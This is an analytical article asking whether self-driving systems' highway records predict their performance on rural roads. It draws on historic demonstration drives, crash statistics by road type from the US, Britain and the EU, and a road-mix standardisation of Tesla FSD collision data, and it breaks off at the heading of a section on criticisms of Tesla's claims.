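# Highway driving as a test of self-driving readiness, and how rural roads differ

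## What highway results are taken to prove

Since the 1980s, engineers have worked on self-driving systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle on public roads with little or no help from a person. The best-known early results came from highway journeys across a country or a continent in which a computer did nearly all of the steering. Company executives, journalists and enthusiasts have since cited highway mileage as evidence that cars will soon drive themselves everywhere. The strength of that evidence depends on what sort of road a highway is, what the human in the car was doing, and how much other roads differ from highways.

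### Roads, systems and their names

In discussions of self-driving, a highway usually means a road where vehicles join and leave by ramps, no traffic crosses, and a barrier or strip of land separates the two directions. Examples include US interstates and freeways, British motorways and German Autobahns. A rural road is any other road outside towns, from a fast two-lane road between market towns to a single-track or gravel lane.

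In the United States, "highway" can mean a freeway, but a "state highway" is any road in a state's numbered network, and many are ordinary two-lane roads with junctions, driveways and oncoming traffic. News reports mix the two senses. In November 2026 California banned Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the country, from the state's freeways. The summary at the top of ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) refers to "state highways", while the article below it correctly refers to "state freeways". A ban from every state highway would have included 19th Avenue in San Francisco, a city street with traffic lights that is also part of State Route 1.

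A supervised system (Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE International) steers and controls speed while a human driver watches and remains responsible. A driverless system (Level 4) drives without needing a human to take over, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A supervised system can make a dangerous mistake every few hundred miles and still finish a long trip without a crash, because the driver corrects it. Its safety record therefore reflects the combined performance of the car and the driver.

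A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, initiated by either the system or the human. An edge case is a situation that is rare in a given set of driving and that the system may handle badly. Rarity depends on where the driving takes place, so a tractor pulling out of a field gate is an edge case in a million miles of motorway data but an ordinary sight on a farm lane.

### Two claims about readiness

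People who call a system "ready" because of its highway record may mean that it is ready for highways (the highway claim) or that its highway results predict how it will perform on other roads (the transfer claim). Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. Highway miles test the highway claim directly, provided there are enough of them and the human driver's role in them is known. Supporting the transfer claim also requires results from other roads, or a good reason to think that conditions there resemble those the system has already encountered.

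The claim that highway results carry over to other roads is usually implied rather than stated. In June 2015 Jeffrey Owens, chief technology officer of the car-parts supplier Delphi, told a US House subcommittee about a Delphi car that had crossed the country driving itself for 99 percent of the trip. The trip took place in daylight, mostly on highways, with an engineer at the wheel. Later in the same statement, Owens (2015), in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey J. Owens*, said that existing driver-assistance technology could "drive a car on its own 99 percent of the time", without mentioning any of these three conditions. He was arguing for wider use of driver assistance alongside a human driver, not for removing the driver. De Vos, in *Testimony of Glen W. De Vos*, repeated the sentence almost word for word to a Senate committee the following year.

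### Why highways look easy

The popular case for starting with highways is simple and has merit. In 2021, a Hacker News user, flerovium, asked in *Ask HN* why the industry was not building cars that drove themselves only on highways, which the post described as "a controlled environment with very few edge cases". The post added that most of a long trip is on the highway and that a car in difficulty can slow down or pull onto the shoulder. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) makes the same observation about freight, where the job is mostly to follow a known route down a highway and at first glance looks straightforward to automate.

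Several features of a highway make it orderly. All the traffic on one side goes the same way, so speeds relative to the car are low. A car doing 60 mph takes over half a minute to close a 150-metre gap to a car ahead doing 50, while two cars meeting head-on at 60 mph each close the same gap in under three seconds. Curves are gentle, so the lane stays in view far ahead and steering corrections are small. Pedestrians and cyclists are normally absent, so a vision system has fewer kinds of objects to recognise and fewer kinds of movement to predict.

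Because highways have no junctions, self-driving cars on them don't face the harder problem of negotiating with other drivers, except in a milder form when merging. Owens listed the four-way stop, where one driver nudges forward to signal an intention to go, among the "gaps" that remained after Delphi's crossing.

Lane markings also help greatly, since early systems depended heavily on them and later ones still use them. Owens called carpool lanes perfect for automated driving because their markings are so clear. But the clarity varies even on main roads. De Vos described wide white stripes in some places and narrow yellow ones in others, some fresh, some faded and some marked with raised bumps. He said Delphi would have to train its cameras further to detect them all.

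These are good reasons to expect success on highways, but they also count against the transfer claim. The more a result depends on an orderly road, the less it can show about driving on a road without that order. Highway driving still provides some evidence, because holding a lane, tracking other vehicles and keeping a safe distance are useful on every road. A system that could not do these things on an interstate would be unlikely to do them on a rural lane with hedges on both sides. Failure on highways would therefore be strong evidence of unreadiness elsewhere, while success is weaker evidence of readiness.

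### The long demonstrations of 1995 and 2015

Highways attracted engineers early, partly because governments could imagine rebuilding them to suit self-driving cars. According to InsideEVs, the US Congress approved $650 million in 1991 to develop technology for fully autonomous cars under a National Automated Highway System, and federally funded researchers looked at embedding magnets and sensors in the road. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh preferred to improve the car rather than change the road.

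In July 1995, the researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem set out for San Diego in Navlab 5, a 1990 Pontiac minivan with one computer and one colour camera. A program called RALPH found the centre of the lane from painted markings, road edges, ruts, discoloured strips of asphalt and the position of the car ahead. According to Jochem's account, published in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015), the van drove autonomously for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent, and the planned route mainly followed Interstates 70 and 15.

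Here, "autonomously" means only that RALPH steered. Researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so the 98.2 percent is a share of the steering and doesn't measure judgement of speed and distance. The researchers also had to take the wheel at times because of new asphalt without lane markings, low sun and shadows. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) says the trip was meant to gather data for improving RALPH and to show that autonomous driving on highways was practical, which is a modest version of the highway claim.

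The European counterpart followed in November, when Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the university of the German armed forces in Munich drove a Mercedes saloon, VaMP, from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. They had fitted the car with black-and-white cameras and a vision system that controlled speed as well as steering. Dickmanns (2021) reports in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* that the car drove itself for more than 1,600 km (about 1,000 miles), some 95 percent of the distance attempted, at up to nearly 180 km/h. According to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on the project's website, the longest unbroken stretch was about 160 km and the car made more than 400 lane changes.

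The safety driver still had a lot to do. The system did not monitor the road behind, so the driver decided when to change lanes and started each change with the indicator. At top speed, the driver also had to spot distant obstacles. The system could not handle construction sites, where German road crews lay yellow markings that override the white ones, because the two look alike in a black-and-white image. It disengaged, failed again after an automatic reset, and left the driver to steer until the site ended. Dickmanns also records that the safety driver once disengaged the system at 170 to 180 km/h, and suspects that the driver did not trust the cameras to see far enough.

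VaMP handled more of the driving task than Navlab 5 and drove faster, so Navlab 5's higher percentage (98 against 95) is not a reason to rank it higher. Neither percentage gives the number of disengagements. Fifty miles of human driving could be one long handover or two hundred short ones, and a driverless car would have had to deal with each of those situations alone.

Twenty years later, Delphi sent an Audi SQ5 with radar, cameras and laser sensors from San Francisco to New York. A Carnegie Mellon spin-off supplied the software. The trip took nine days and crossed 15 states. Delphi put the distance at nearly 3,400 miles and said 99 percent of the drive was "in fully automated mode", which this time meant that the car controlled its speed as well as its steering.

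Accounts differ on when a human drove the remaining one percent of the trip, about 34 miles. Durbin (2015), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that drivers took control only in very tricky situations, such as a construction zone. *Wired*, as quoted in Reason's *Robo-Car Drives Across Country 99 Percent Autonomously*, said the human drove only when the car left the highway for city streets. If *Wired* was right, the 99 percent mostly measures how much of the route was highway, and the trip provides no evidence about city streets, because the car never drove itself on them. However, Ratchet+Wrench's *Delphi Completes First Coast-to-Coast Automated Drive* (2015) lists traffic circles among the situations the car encountered, which counts against *Wired*'s account. Owens's testimony gives no breakdown by road type that would settle the question. In either account, the harder roads were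 a very small part of the route, and The Robot Report conceded that a mostly highway route gave the car little exposure to the difficult scenarios of city driving.

In *Delphi completes trans-continental drive, and Hyundai goes big* (2015), Brad Templeton called Delphi's 99 percent both impressive and unimpressive, and compared it with the 95 percent Dickmanns had reported two decades earlier. Both descriptions seem right. Few teams had tried such a long and varied route, but a car with nobody at the wheel would have to drive the remaining 34 miles too.

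### From demonstration to service

Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that, at the time of its trip, the Carnegie Mellon team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. He now thought commercial vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" off. In *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, Freeman (2017) asked why the roads were not full of autonomous cars 22 years after Navlab 5. Experts said the technology was neither good enough nor cheap enough for widespread use. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, 25 years after the 1995 demonstrations and five years after Delphi's. The service began on streets in the suburbs of Phoenix, not on highways.

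Driverless cars still do most of their driving on city streets. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, but the comparison with human crash rates that it publishes beside that total excludes freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists 13 operating areas, five of them with freeway rides, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo has offered no public freeway rides anywhere since 11 November 2026, after California banned it from freeways because its cars drove into construction zones. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

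Construction zones had stopped VaMP in 1995 too, but when its system disengaged, a person took over. Waymo's cars had no person at the wheel to do so. A system can thus be fit for service on city streets while a regulator judges it unfit for highways, which counts against the view that every system masters highways before moving on to other roads.

Driverless trucks carry freight on highways. Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the company is expanding its operations with a new generation of vehicles. In *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, Herger (2026) comments on one such truck filmed on a Texas interstate and notes that they are still rare on public roads.

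Supervised driving has spread more widely than driverless services. Drivers can use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on highways, city streets and country roads, as long as they keep watching. *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026) lists the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic among the countries that had allowed it by mid-November. Italy followed about a week later, and Chen (2026), in *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*, expected a European Union vote before the end of the year. Waymo's taxis serve metropolitan areas and Aurora's trucks run mainly between freight depots along interstates, so a self-driving car on an American country road in late 2026 almost always has a human in the driver's seat who is responsible for what it does.

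## Where people drive and where they are killed

In the United States, highways make up under 2 percent of road length but account for 35 percent of the miles people drive and 16 percent of road deaths. A self-driving system with a long highway record has therefore been tested on roads where human drivers also cover great distances and seldom kill anyone. Most deaths happen on other roads, for reasons that differ between urban and rural areas.

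### Length, miles and deaths

Road length gives a rough idea of how many different places a self-driving system would have to handle. Miles driven indicate how much use people would get from it there, and deaths show where human driving does the most harm now.

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US government's roads agency, sorts roads by function and lists interstates and other freeways separately. In the table below, the US figures for road length come from FHWA's *Public Road and Street Length, 1980*, those for miles driven from its *Functional System Travel* (2025), and those for deaths from its *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes, 1980* (2025). The British rows come from the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), and the EU row comes from the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*.

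| Share of | Highways | Other rural roads | Other urban roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| US road length, 2024 | 2% | 69% | 29% |
| US miles driven, 2024 | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| US deaths, 2023 | 16% | 36% | 47% |
| British miles driven, 2024 | 21% | 45% | 35% |
| British deaths, 2024 | 6% | 60% | 35% |
| EU deaths, 2024 | 8% | 53% | 38% |

About five in six US road deaths occur on roads other than highways, as do 94 percent of those in Great Britain. The US death figures are from a year earlier than the US mileage figures, and FHWA has no road class for 1 percent of the deaths.

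The shares change slowly. Get Driving Test Ready's *Learning to Drive on Rural Roads* (2026), a guide for British learners, cites the final statistics for 2025 and reports the same 45 percent of traffic and 60 percent of deaths. Total deaths in Great Britain fell by 4 percent that year to 1,538, according to the transport research company TRL (2026). In the EU, they fell from about 19,940 in 2024 (Euronews, 2026) to 19,350 in 2025, the final count in the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026).

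Road length exaggerates the importance of the smallest roads. FHWA's "rural local" class, mostly minor roads that give access to farms and houses, makes up 48 percent of US road length but carries 4 percent of the miles driven and accounts for 5 percent of the deaths. On an average day about 180 vehicles pass a given point on one of these roads, or one every eight minutes, compared with about 47,000 on a highway. The 180 is rough because states estimate traffic on local roads from models or by other indirect means. Great Britain has a similar imbalance. The Department for Transport's *Road lengths in Great Britain* lists 2,300 miles of motorway out of 247,200 miles of road, and its *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2024* estimates that a typical stretch of motorway carried 55 times the traffic of a minor road.

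In the US, nearly four in five rural road deaths off the highways happen on arterials and major collectors, the larger roads that link towns. These ordinary fast roads account for more deaths than single-track lanes, though the lanes may be a harder driving test.

The highway share also depends on the vehicle. Combination trucks (tractor units pulling trailers) did 57 percent of their 2024 miles on interstates, while cars and other light vehicles did 24 percent, based on mileage in FHWA's *Annual Vehicle Distance Traveled in Miles and Related Data* (2026). A system that works only on interstates could therefore drive more than half of combination trucks' miles but only about a quarter of light vehicles' miles. This gives freight companies a good reason to start there, and a system that can drive on highways is worth more to them than to a private buyer. A motorway-only system would do even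 less for British car owners, because motorways carried only 19 percent of car miles in 2025, while 'A' roads (the main roads below motorway level) carried 45 percent and minor roads 36 percent, according to the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025*.

### Whether "rural" includes highways

Rajamani, Alai and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Vehicle Challenges for the US Rural Midwest* that about 75 percent of US roads are rural, and that the risk of dying in a crash is 62 percent higher on a rural road than on an urban one for a trip of the same length. They credit the 62 percent figure to the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices.

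The first figure is a little high. FHWA's 2024 table has 2.96 million rural miles out of 4.21 million, or 70 percent. The second was about right for its time but is now out of date. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, the rural death rate was 60 percent higher than the urban one in 2020. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 2024 rates of 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in rural areas and 1.01 in urban areas, a difference of 54 percent. In 2015 the rural rate was well over twice the urban one. The gap narrowed over the next nine years because the rural rate fell by 19 percent and the urban rate rose by 25 percent.

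Neither agency's definition of "rural" quite fits this subject. NHTSA counts everything outside the urban boundaries that states draw from census maps, including interstates through open country. Rural interstates account for about 27 percent of the miles driven on US rural roads but only 11 percent of rural deaths, so including them lowers the rural death rate. British and EU statisticians separate motorways from rural roads. The Department for Transport classes a road as urban if it lies in a settlement of at least 10,000 people (more than 3,000 in Scotland), calls the remaining roads rural, and reports motorways separately. The National Technical University of Athens (NTUA), which worked on the Commission's report on rural areas, describes its rural roads as public roads outside urban boundary signs, excluding motorways.

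In the United States, dividing FHWA's 2023 road deaths by its 2023 mileage gives 0.60 deaths per 100 million miles on interstates, 1.24 on all other urban roads and 2.00 on all other rural roads. The last two groups include some non-interstate freeways, which the 2023 mileage does not list separately. Using the 2024 mileage to remove them leaves the rural rate near 2.0 and raises the urban rate to about 1.35. On either calculation, a mile on a rural road off the highway is more than three times as deadly as a highway mile and roughly one and a half times as deadly as a mile on a city street. The gap is wider in Great Britain, where a mile on a rural road is nearly five times as deadly as a motorway mile.

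These ratios hold only within a country. US interstates had 6.0 deaths per billion miles in 2023, about the same as British rural roads in 2024, at 6.3, while British motorways had 1.3. A claim that a system is "safer than a human on the highway" therefore needs to specify the country. The British rural category includes fast dual carriageways that resemble motorways as well as single-track lanes, so the rate for country roads in the everyday sense could be higher than 6.3.

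### More crashes in town, more deaths in the country

Per mile driven, city streets have the most crashes and rural roads have the most deaths. In Britain in 2024, police recorded 675 casualties (people killed or injured) per billion vehicle miles on urban roads, 287 on rural roads and 72 on motorways, according to the Department for Transport. That is one casualty for every 1.5 million miles on urban roads, 3.5 million on rural roads and 14 million on motorways. The death rates per billion vehicle miles were 4.7 on urban roads, 6.3 on rural roads and 1.3 on motorways.

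One crash can injure several people, so casualty rates can differ from collision rates. But Transport Scotland's *Reported collisions by road type and severity* shows that collision rates are also higher on built-up roads than on other roads, and lower on motorways than on 'A' roads.

A death rate depends on how often people are hurt and what share of them die. In Great Britain in 2024, 0.7 percent of urban casualties died, compared with 2.2 percent on rural roads and 1.8 percent on motorways. Motorways have few deaths mainly because few people are hurt on them, not because their crashes are mild. Rural roads have four times as many casualties per mile as motorways, and those casualties are slightly more likely to die. The percentages are somewhat too high because the police never hear of many minor injuries, and the comparison would change if drivers under-reported more on one kind of road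 than on another.

Highways have a low casualty rate despite their heavy traffic. About 47,000 vehicles a day pass an average point on a US highway, compared with about 3,200 on other urban roads and about 670 on other rural roads. City streets have junctions and pedestrians that highways lack, so drivers there collide often, but usually at speeds that people survive. Of the 11,764 people who died in US intersection crashes in 2024, 72 percent died in urban areas.

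Speed accounts for much of the difference in severity. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a crash at 60 mph involves four times as much energy as one at 30. In Scotland, roads with limits above 40 mph had 42 percent of casualties in 2024 and 43 percent of serious injuries, but 65 percent of deaths, which Transport Scotland attributes to higher speeds in *Reported casualties by type of road*. In the United States, 72 percent of drivers in rural fatal crashes were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, while 66 percent of those in urban fatal crashes were on roads with limits of 50 mph or less. In Great Britain, the speed limit for cars is 60 mph on most undivided country roads, including many narrow, winding ones. Excluding motorways, more people died on 60 mph roads in 2025 than on roads with any other limit.

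This has more to do with how fast the road allows people to drive than with how many break the limit. NHTSA classed 28 percent of rural deaths and 29 percent of urban deaths as speeding-related, a category that includes driving too fast for the conditions.

The type of crash matters even more. NHTSA counts a crash as a "roadway departure" when a vehicle crosses the edge line or centre line or leaves the road, so the category includes both cars that hit trees and cars that hit oncoming traffic. These crashes caused 63 percent of rural traffic deaths in the US in 2024 and 36 percent of urban ones, or 0.98 and 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles. That difference of 0.62 is larger than the 0.55 gap between the overall rural and urban death rates. The death rate at intersections is slightly lower in rural areas (0.31 against 0.38 per 100 million miles). Some crashes may fall into both categories,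 but the main reason rural driving kills more Americans per mile is that vehicles leave their lanes at speed near trees, ditches or other cars.

Rural interstates cannot account for this pattern. Even if every death on a rural highway were a roadway departure, such crashes would still cause about 57 percent of deaths on the remaining rural roads. The finding is partly encouraging for self-driving systems, because highway driving exercises lane-keeping more than any other skill. A system that never drifted out of its lane might prevent many of these deaths. But it would have to stay in its lane on bends and where markings are missing, and it could do less about an oncoming human driver who crosses the centre line.

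The effect of distance from a hospital is harder to assess. Of the drivers who died in US rural crashes in 2024, 67 percent died at the scene, compared with 50 percent in urban areas. Ambulances probably take longer to reach rural crashes, and those crashes are probably more violent and more likely to kill people at once. Either could explain the difference, and the two effects cannot be separated using these percentages alone. About 2 percent of the drivers whom crews took to hospital died on the way, and those deaths were split almost evenly between rural and urban areas.

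Alcohol does not explain the gap either, because 30 percent of deaths in both areas involved a driver over the limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. Without those deaths, the rates are 1.09 per 100 million miles in rural areas and 0.70 in urban ones, so the rural rate is still about one and a half times the urban rate. Seat belts make some difference, but observed front-seat use is similar, at 89 percent in rural areas and 92 percent in urban ones. A computer cannot drive drunk, which is an advantage on every kind of road, but that alone would not make a rural mile as safe as an urban one.

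About 85 percent of US rural deaths happened when it was clear or cloudy, so bad weather isn't the main problem either. Just over half happened in daylight. After dark, 88 percent of rural deaths happened where there was no street lighting, compared with 36 percent of urban deaths. A camera system trained under urban street lamps would have only headlights to light the road where most of these rural deaths happened.

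### From types of road to driving situations

Road type is only a rough guide to what a driver meets. An engineer would rather know how often another vehicle cuts in, an oncoming car strays over the line, an animal runs out or a van blocks the lane. Casualty statistics are a poor source for this. The Department for Transport's figures cover only injury collisions known to the police, so they don't count the times a driver brakes soon enough to avoid a deer.

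The missing information matters because a situation's deaths per mile depend on both how often it arises and how often it is fatal. Suppose two situations each cause one death per billion miles. One arises every 10 miles, but drivers handle it so well that only one encounter in 100 million is fatal. The other arises every 100,000 miles, and one encounter in 10,000 is fatal. A casualty table would show the two as equal. A test fleet that drove a million miles would meet the common one 100,000 times and the rare one about ten times, so it would provide much less evidence about the rare one. A computer's chance of failing in each situation could also be quite different from a human's, so current death counts are only a loose guide to where a self-driving system would have trouble.

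Even when police record a crash, the categories describe how it ended more than how it began. A driver who fell asleep, one who swerved around a deer and one who took a bend too fast may all be classed as roadway departures. NHTSA breaks down rural and urban deaths by time of day, light, weather, roadway departure and intersection, but does not list cut-ins, animals or blocked lanes separately. British police officers can select up to six factors they think contributed to a collision. In 2024, they chose at least one speed-related factor in 59 percent of the fatal collisions for which they recorded any factors, and at least one related to behaviour or inexperience in 52 percent. These speed and behaviour factors are judgements about drivers and give little idea of what the drivers faced.

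Intersections are the only situation here with good national figures. Rajamani and colleagues write that nearly two-thirds of Minnesota's fatal and serious-injury crashes occur at rural intersections, but nationally only 8 percent of road deaths occur there. A state can differ from the nation, and serious injuries may not follow the same pattern as deaths, but the gap is so wide that the Minnesota figure needs a better source before anyone uses it for planning. More plausibly, they also write that over 80 percent of deaths at rural intersections happen where there are no traffic signals. At these intersections, a car has to judge gaps in fast traffic for itself.

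Researchers count situations that end harmlessly in two main ways. In naturalistic driving studies, they fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record months of everyday trips. For trajectory datasets, they film traffic from a drone or a roadside mast, or log it from a test car's own sensors, and extract the path of every vehicle. Either method can provide the number of encounters per mile or per hour, which casualty tables lack, but only for the roads recorded. For example, drone footage of a motorway can capture many cut-ins, but not how two cars get past each other on a lane with one passing place.

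Recording ordinary drivers does not fully solve the problem, because they spend little time on the smallest roads. If volunteers drove a million miles on the same mix of roads as Americans in general, about 350,000 of those miles would be on highways and 216,000 on other rural roads. Only about 40,000 would be on rural local roads, which make up nearly half the network. An event that happens once in 100,000 miles on those roads would probably not appear in the recordings.

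## How the road mix changes a safety figure

Crash rates differ so much between types of road that a fleet's overall rate depends on where its cars drive as well as on how well they drive. A fleet that keeps to highways will have few crashes per mile even if its driving is ordinary. A fair comparison of two fleets has to adjust their crash rates to the same mix of roads, which is simple arithmetic if their operators have published miles and crashes for each type of road.

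### Adding up a crash rate

A fleet's road mix is the share of its miles on each type of road. To get the overall crash rate, multiply each share by the crash rate on that type of road and add up the results:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + (share₃ × rate₃) + …

A standardised rate uses the same sum, but with the shares of a chosen common road mix instead of the fleet's own. Once an analyst has standardised two fleets' rates to the same mix, any remaining difference comes from the fleets' rates on each type of road.

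Suppose human drivers have 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 on other roads, while a self-driving system has 0.25 and 1.25. The system's crash rate is 25 percent higher on both. Humans drive 45 percent of their miles on highways, so their overall rate is 0.64. The system drives 90 percent of its miles on highways, so its overall rate is 0.35. It appears to crash 45 percent less often than people do, but only because it drives more of its miles on highways. On the humans' road mix, its rate would be 0.80, 25 percent above theirs.

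Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen only if the two fleets have different road mixes and some roads are riskier than others, and both conditions usually hold for self-driving cars. Standardising both fleets to the same road mix removes the reversal, because the ratio between their overall rates must then lie between the lowest and highest ratios for each type of road. A system that is worse on every type of road therefore can't appear safer overall.

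### Tesla's collisions by class of road

Few companies publish enough data for this calculation, but Tesla does for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety statistics that Tesla compiled to support the system's approval in Europe, lists miles and collisions for four classes of road. The table below covers North America from January to October 2025. The manual drivers were in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. A major collision is one that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

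| Road class | FSD's share of miles | Manual share of miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors are the more important streets inside towns, and local access roads are mostly residential and service roads.

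Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or 0.200 per million miles. Manual drivers had 12,668 in 25.0 billion miles, or 0.507 per million, which is 2.5 times FSD's rate. But FSD did a far larger share of its driving on highways, where manual drivers also crash least. Weighting FSD's rate on each type of road by that road type's share of manual miles gives (0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) = 0.262 major collisions per million miles. The manual rate is 1.9 times this adjusted rate.

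The manual mix is only one possible standard. The next table shows results for others, including one that puts 35 percent of miles on highways, which is the US national share, and divides the rest in the same proportions as the manual drivers' miles. It also shows the same calculation for the same ten months of 2024.

| Road mix | FSD | Manual | Manual rate ÷ FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, each fleet's own | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 |
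| 2025, manual mix for both | 0.262 | 0.507 | 1.9 |
| 2025, FSD's mix for both | 0.200 | 0.394 | 2.0 |
| 2025, 35% highways for both | 0.290 | 0.565 | 1.9 |
| 2024, each fleet's own | 0.251 | 0.518 | 2.1 |
| 2024, manual mix for both | 0.406 | 0.518 | 1.3 |

The choice of road mix makes little difference to the 2025 comparison, provided both fleets get the same one. A favourable mix can lower a fleet's rate without any better driving. The manual drivers' rate would drop by 22 percent on FSD's mix. Their rate on highways alone was 2.4 times lower than their rate on all roads, a difference nearly as large as FSD's raw advantage over them.

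The road mix inflated FSD's advantage, but FSD's rate was still lower than for manual driving in every road class, by 45 percent on highways, 69 percent on arterials, 50 percent on urban collectors and 40 percent on local roads. This supports a limited version of the transfer claim, because drivers who used FSD did better than manual drivers off the highway as well as on it.

FSD's rate of major collisions was five times as high on local roads as on highways, and the manual drivers' rate was 4.7 times as high. FSD went 8.5 million miles between major collisions on highways and 1.7 million on local roads, so applying the highway figure to local roads would overestimate the distance fivefold.

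Averaging by mileage share works only with collisions per mile, but Tesla presents its public figures as miles per collision. An analyst who averages FSD's four miles-per-collision figures this way gets 6.7 million miles between major collisions, when the fleet actually averaged 5.0 million.

### How much could be chance

FSD drove only 4 percent of its miles on local roads, but those roads account for a quarter of its rate when it is standardised to the manual drivers' road mix. FSD had 49 major collisions on local roads, 15 of them in October. Its local-road rate that month was 1.16, slightly above the manual drivers' 1.03. Fifteen collisions are too few to conclude much from, and Tesla puts the plausible range for FSD's October rate at 0.65 to 1.91. For the ten months together, FSD's standardised advantage is between about 1.7 and 2.2, allowing for sampling error alone.

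The 2024 figures are much weaker. FSD's local-road rate was 1.039, based on only 14 FSD collisions, against 1.021 for manual driving. The raw overall advantage was 2.1, but more than half of that gap came from the road mix, that is, from where people used the system. The standardised advantage was 1.3, and could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6.

A change in the road mix can also hide progress. FSD's overall rate fell by 20 percent between the two years, while highways fell from 68 to 63 percent of its miles, which Tesla attributes to a major software release at the end of 2024. When both years are weighted by the 2025 road mix for manual driving, the rate fell by 36 percent. The improvement was statistically clear only on urban collectors, where FSD's rate fell by 43 percent. Its highway rate rose by 17 percent, which is well within what chance could produce.

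Minor collisions follow the same pattern as major ones. Tesla defines them as impacts that change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h without setting off an airbag or similar restraint. In 2025, FSD had 2.6 times fewer minor collisions on each fleet's own road mix and 2.1 times fewer on the manual fleet's mix. There were 1,153 minor collisions, three times as many as major ones, so the result is less affected by chance.

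### Differences within a class of road

Standardising for road mix removes only the differences between the classes an analyst uses, and Tesla has no rural class, so no choice of mix can turn its figures into a rural crash rate. A fast two-lane road between towns would presumably count as an arterial. A narrow lane between two villages fits none of Tesla's classes, since its urban collectors lie inside settlements and its local access roads serve only to reach an address, typically at under 30 km/h. FSD's arterial rate is close to its highway rate, but that is not necessarily good news for country driving, because Tesla describes arterials as having few driveways or stops, with a flow that "mimics that of highway roads".

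Road mix can also distort a comparison within a single road class. Suppose quiet arterials had 0.2 major collisions per million miles and busy ones had 0.7, regardless of who was driving. If manual drivers split their arterial miles about evenly between the two and FSD users drove 90 percent of theirs on quiet ones, FSD's rate would be 44 percent lower without any difference in driving. These numbers are invented, but FSD's largest advantage is on arterials, and the published figures don't rule out that some of it arose this way.

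Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that any of these could influence when drivers switch FSD on. It describes the results as associations and "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". That caution is right, but it is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement on the same page that the evidence "demonstrates equivalent or superior safety performance".

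Time of day is the factor whose effect is easiest to bound. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, measured human crash rates on surface streets in four US counties where Waymo operates. Between midnight and 4 a.m., the rates were 2.0 to 6.2 times the overall average, depending on the day and the severity of the crash. But Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts only 1.5 percent of human mileage in those hours. Even at the highest of those rates, if Tesla owners never used FSD in those hours, FSD's crash rate would fall by less than a tenth. Time of day could matter more where nights are riskier, but it is very unlikely to explain a crash rate half that of manual driving.

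There is no comparable way to limit the effect of weather, traffic or the driver's own judgement. Drivers can take over before a difficult junction and switch FSD back on afterwards, so the riskiest half-mile counts as manual driving. The bias could work against FSD if tired drivers use it more, but on balance it seems more likely to favour FSD.

The vehicles may differ too. Tesla limits the FSD group to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group can be any Tesla with active safety features. If the newer cars brake better in an emergency, or attract more careful owners, the comparison will make FSD look safer than it is.

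Like the record of any supervised system, these figures measure the car and the human driver together. A collision counts against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, but a mistake that the driver corrects in time is not counted. If drivers watch more closely on local streets than on a straight interstate, the system's own ability could differ more between the two kinds of road than the figures show.

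A standardised rate of major collisions counts an airbag deployment at 25 mph the same as one at 70 mph, so it doesn't measure deaths either. It also counts rural and city crashes equally. Rural roads have fewer casualties than city streets, but more deaths per mile.

A safety comparison also depends on where the human drivers are. In Europe, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.619 on local roads, almost the same as FSD's rates in North America. Across all roads, the European drivers' collision rate was 1.4 times FSD's, or 1.2 times after adjusting FSD's rate to their road mix. Tesla's summary describes FSD as safer on every class of road, but the highway rates in its table are about equal. These figures don't measure FSD's safety in Europe, because all its collisions happened in North America. They do show that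 a system can look about twice as safe as the drivers around it but only slightly safer than drivers of the same make of car on another continent.

### Criticisms of Tesla's public claims

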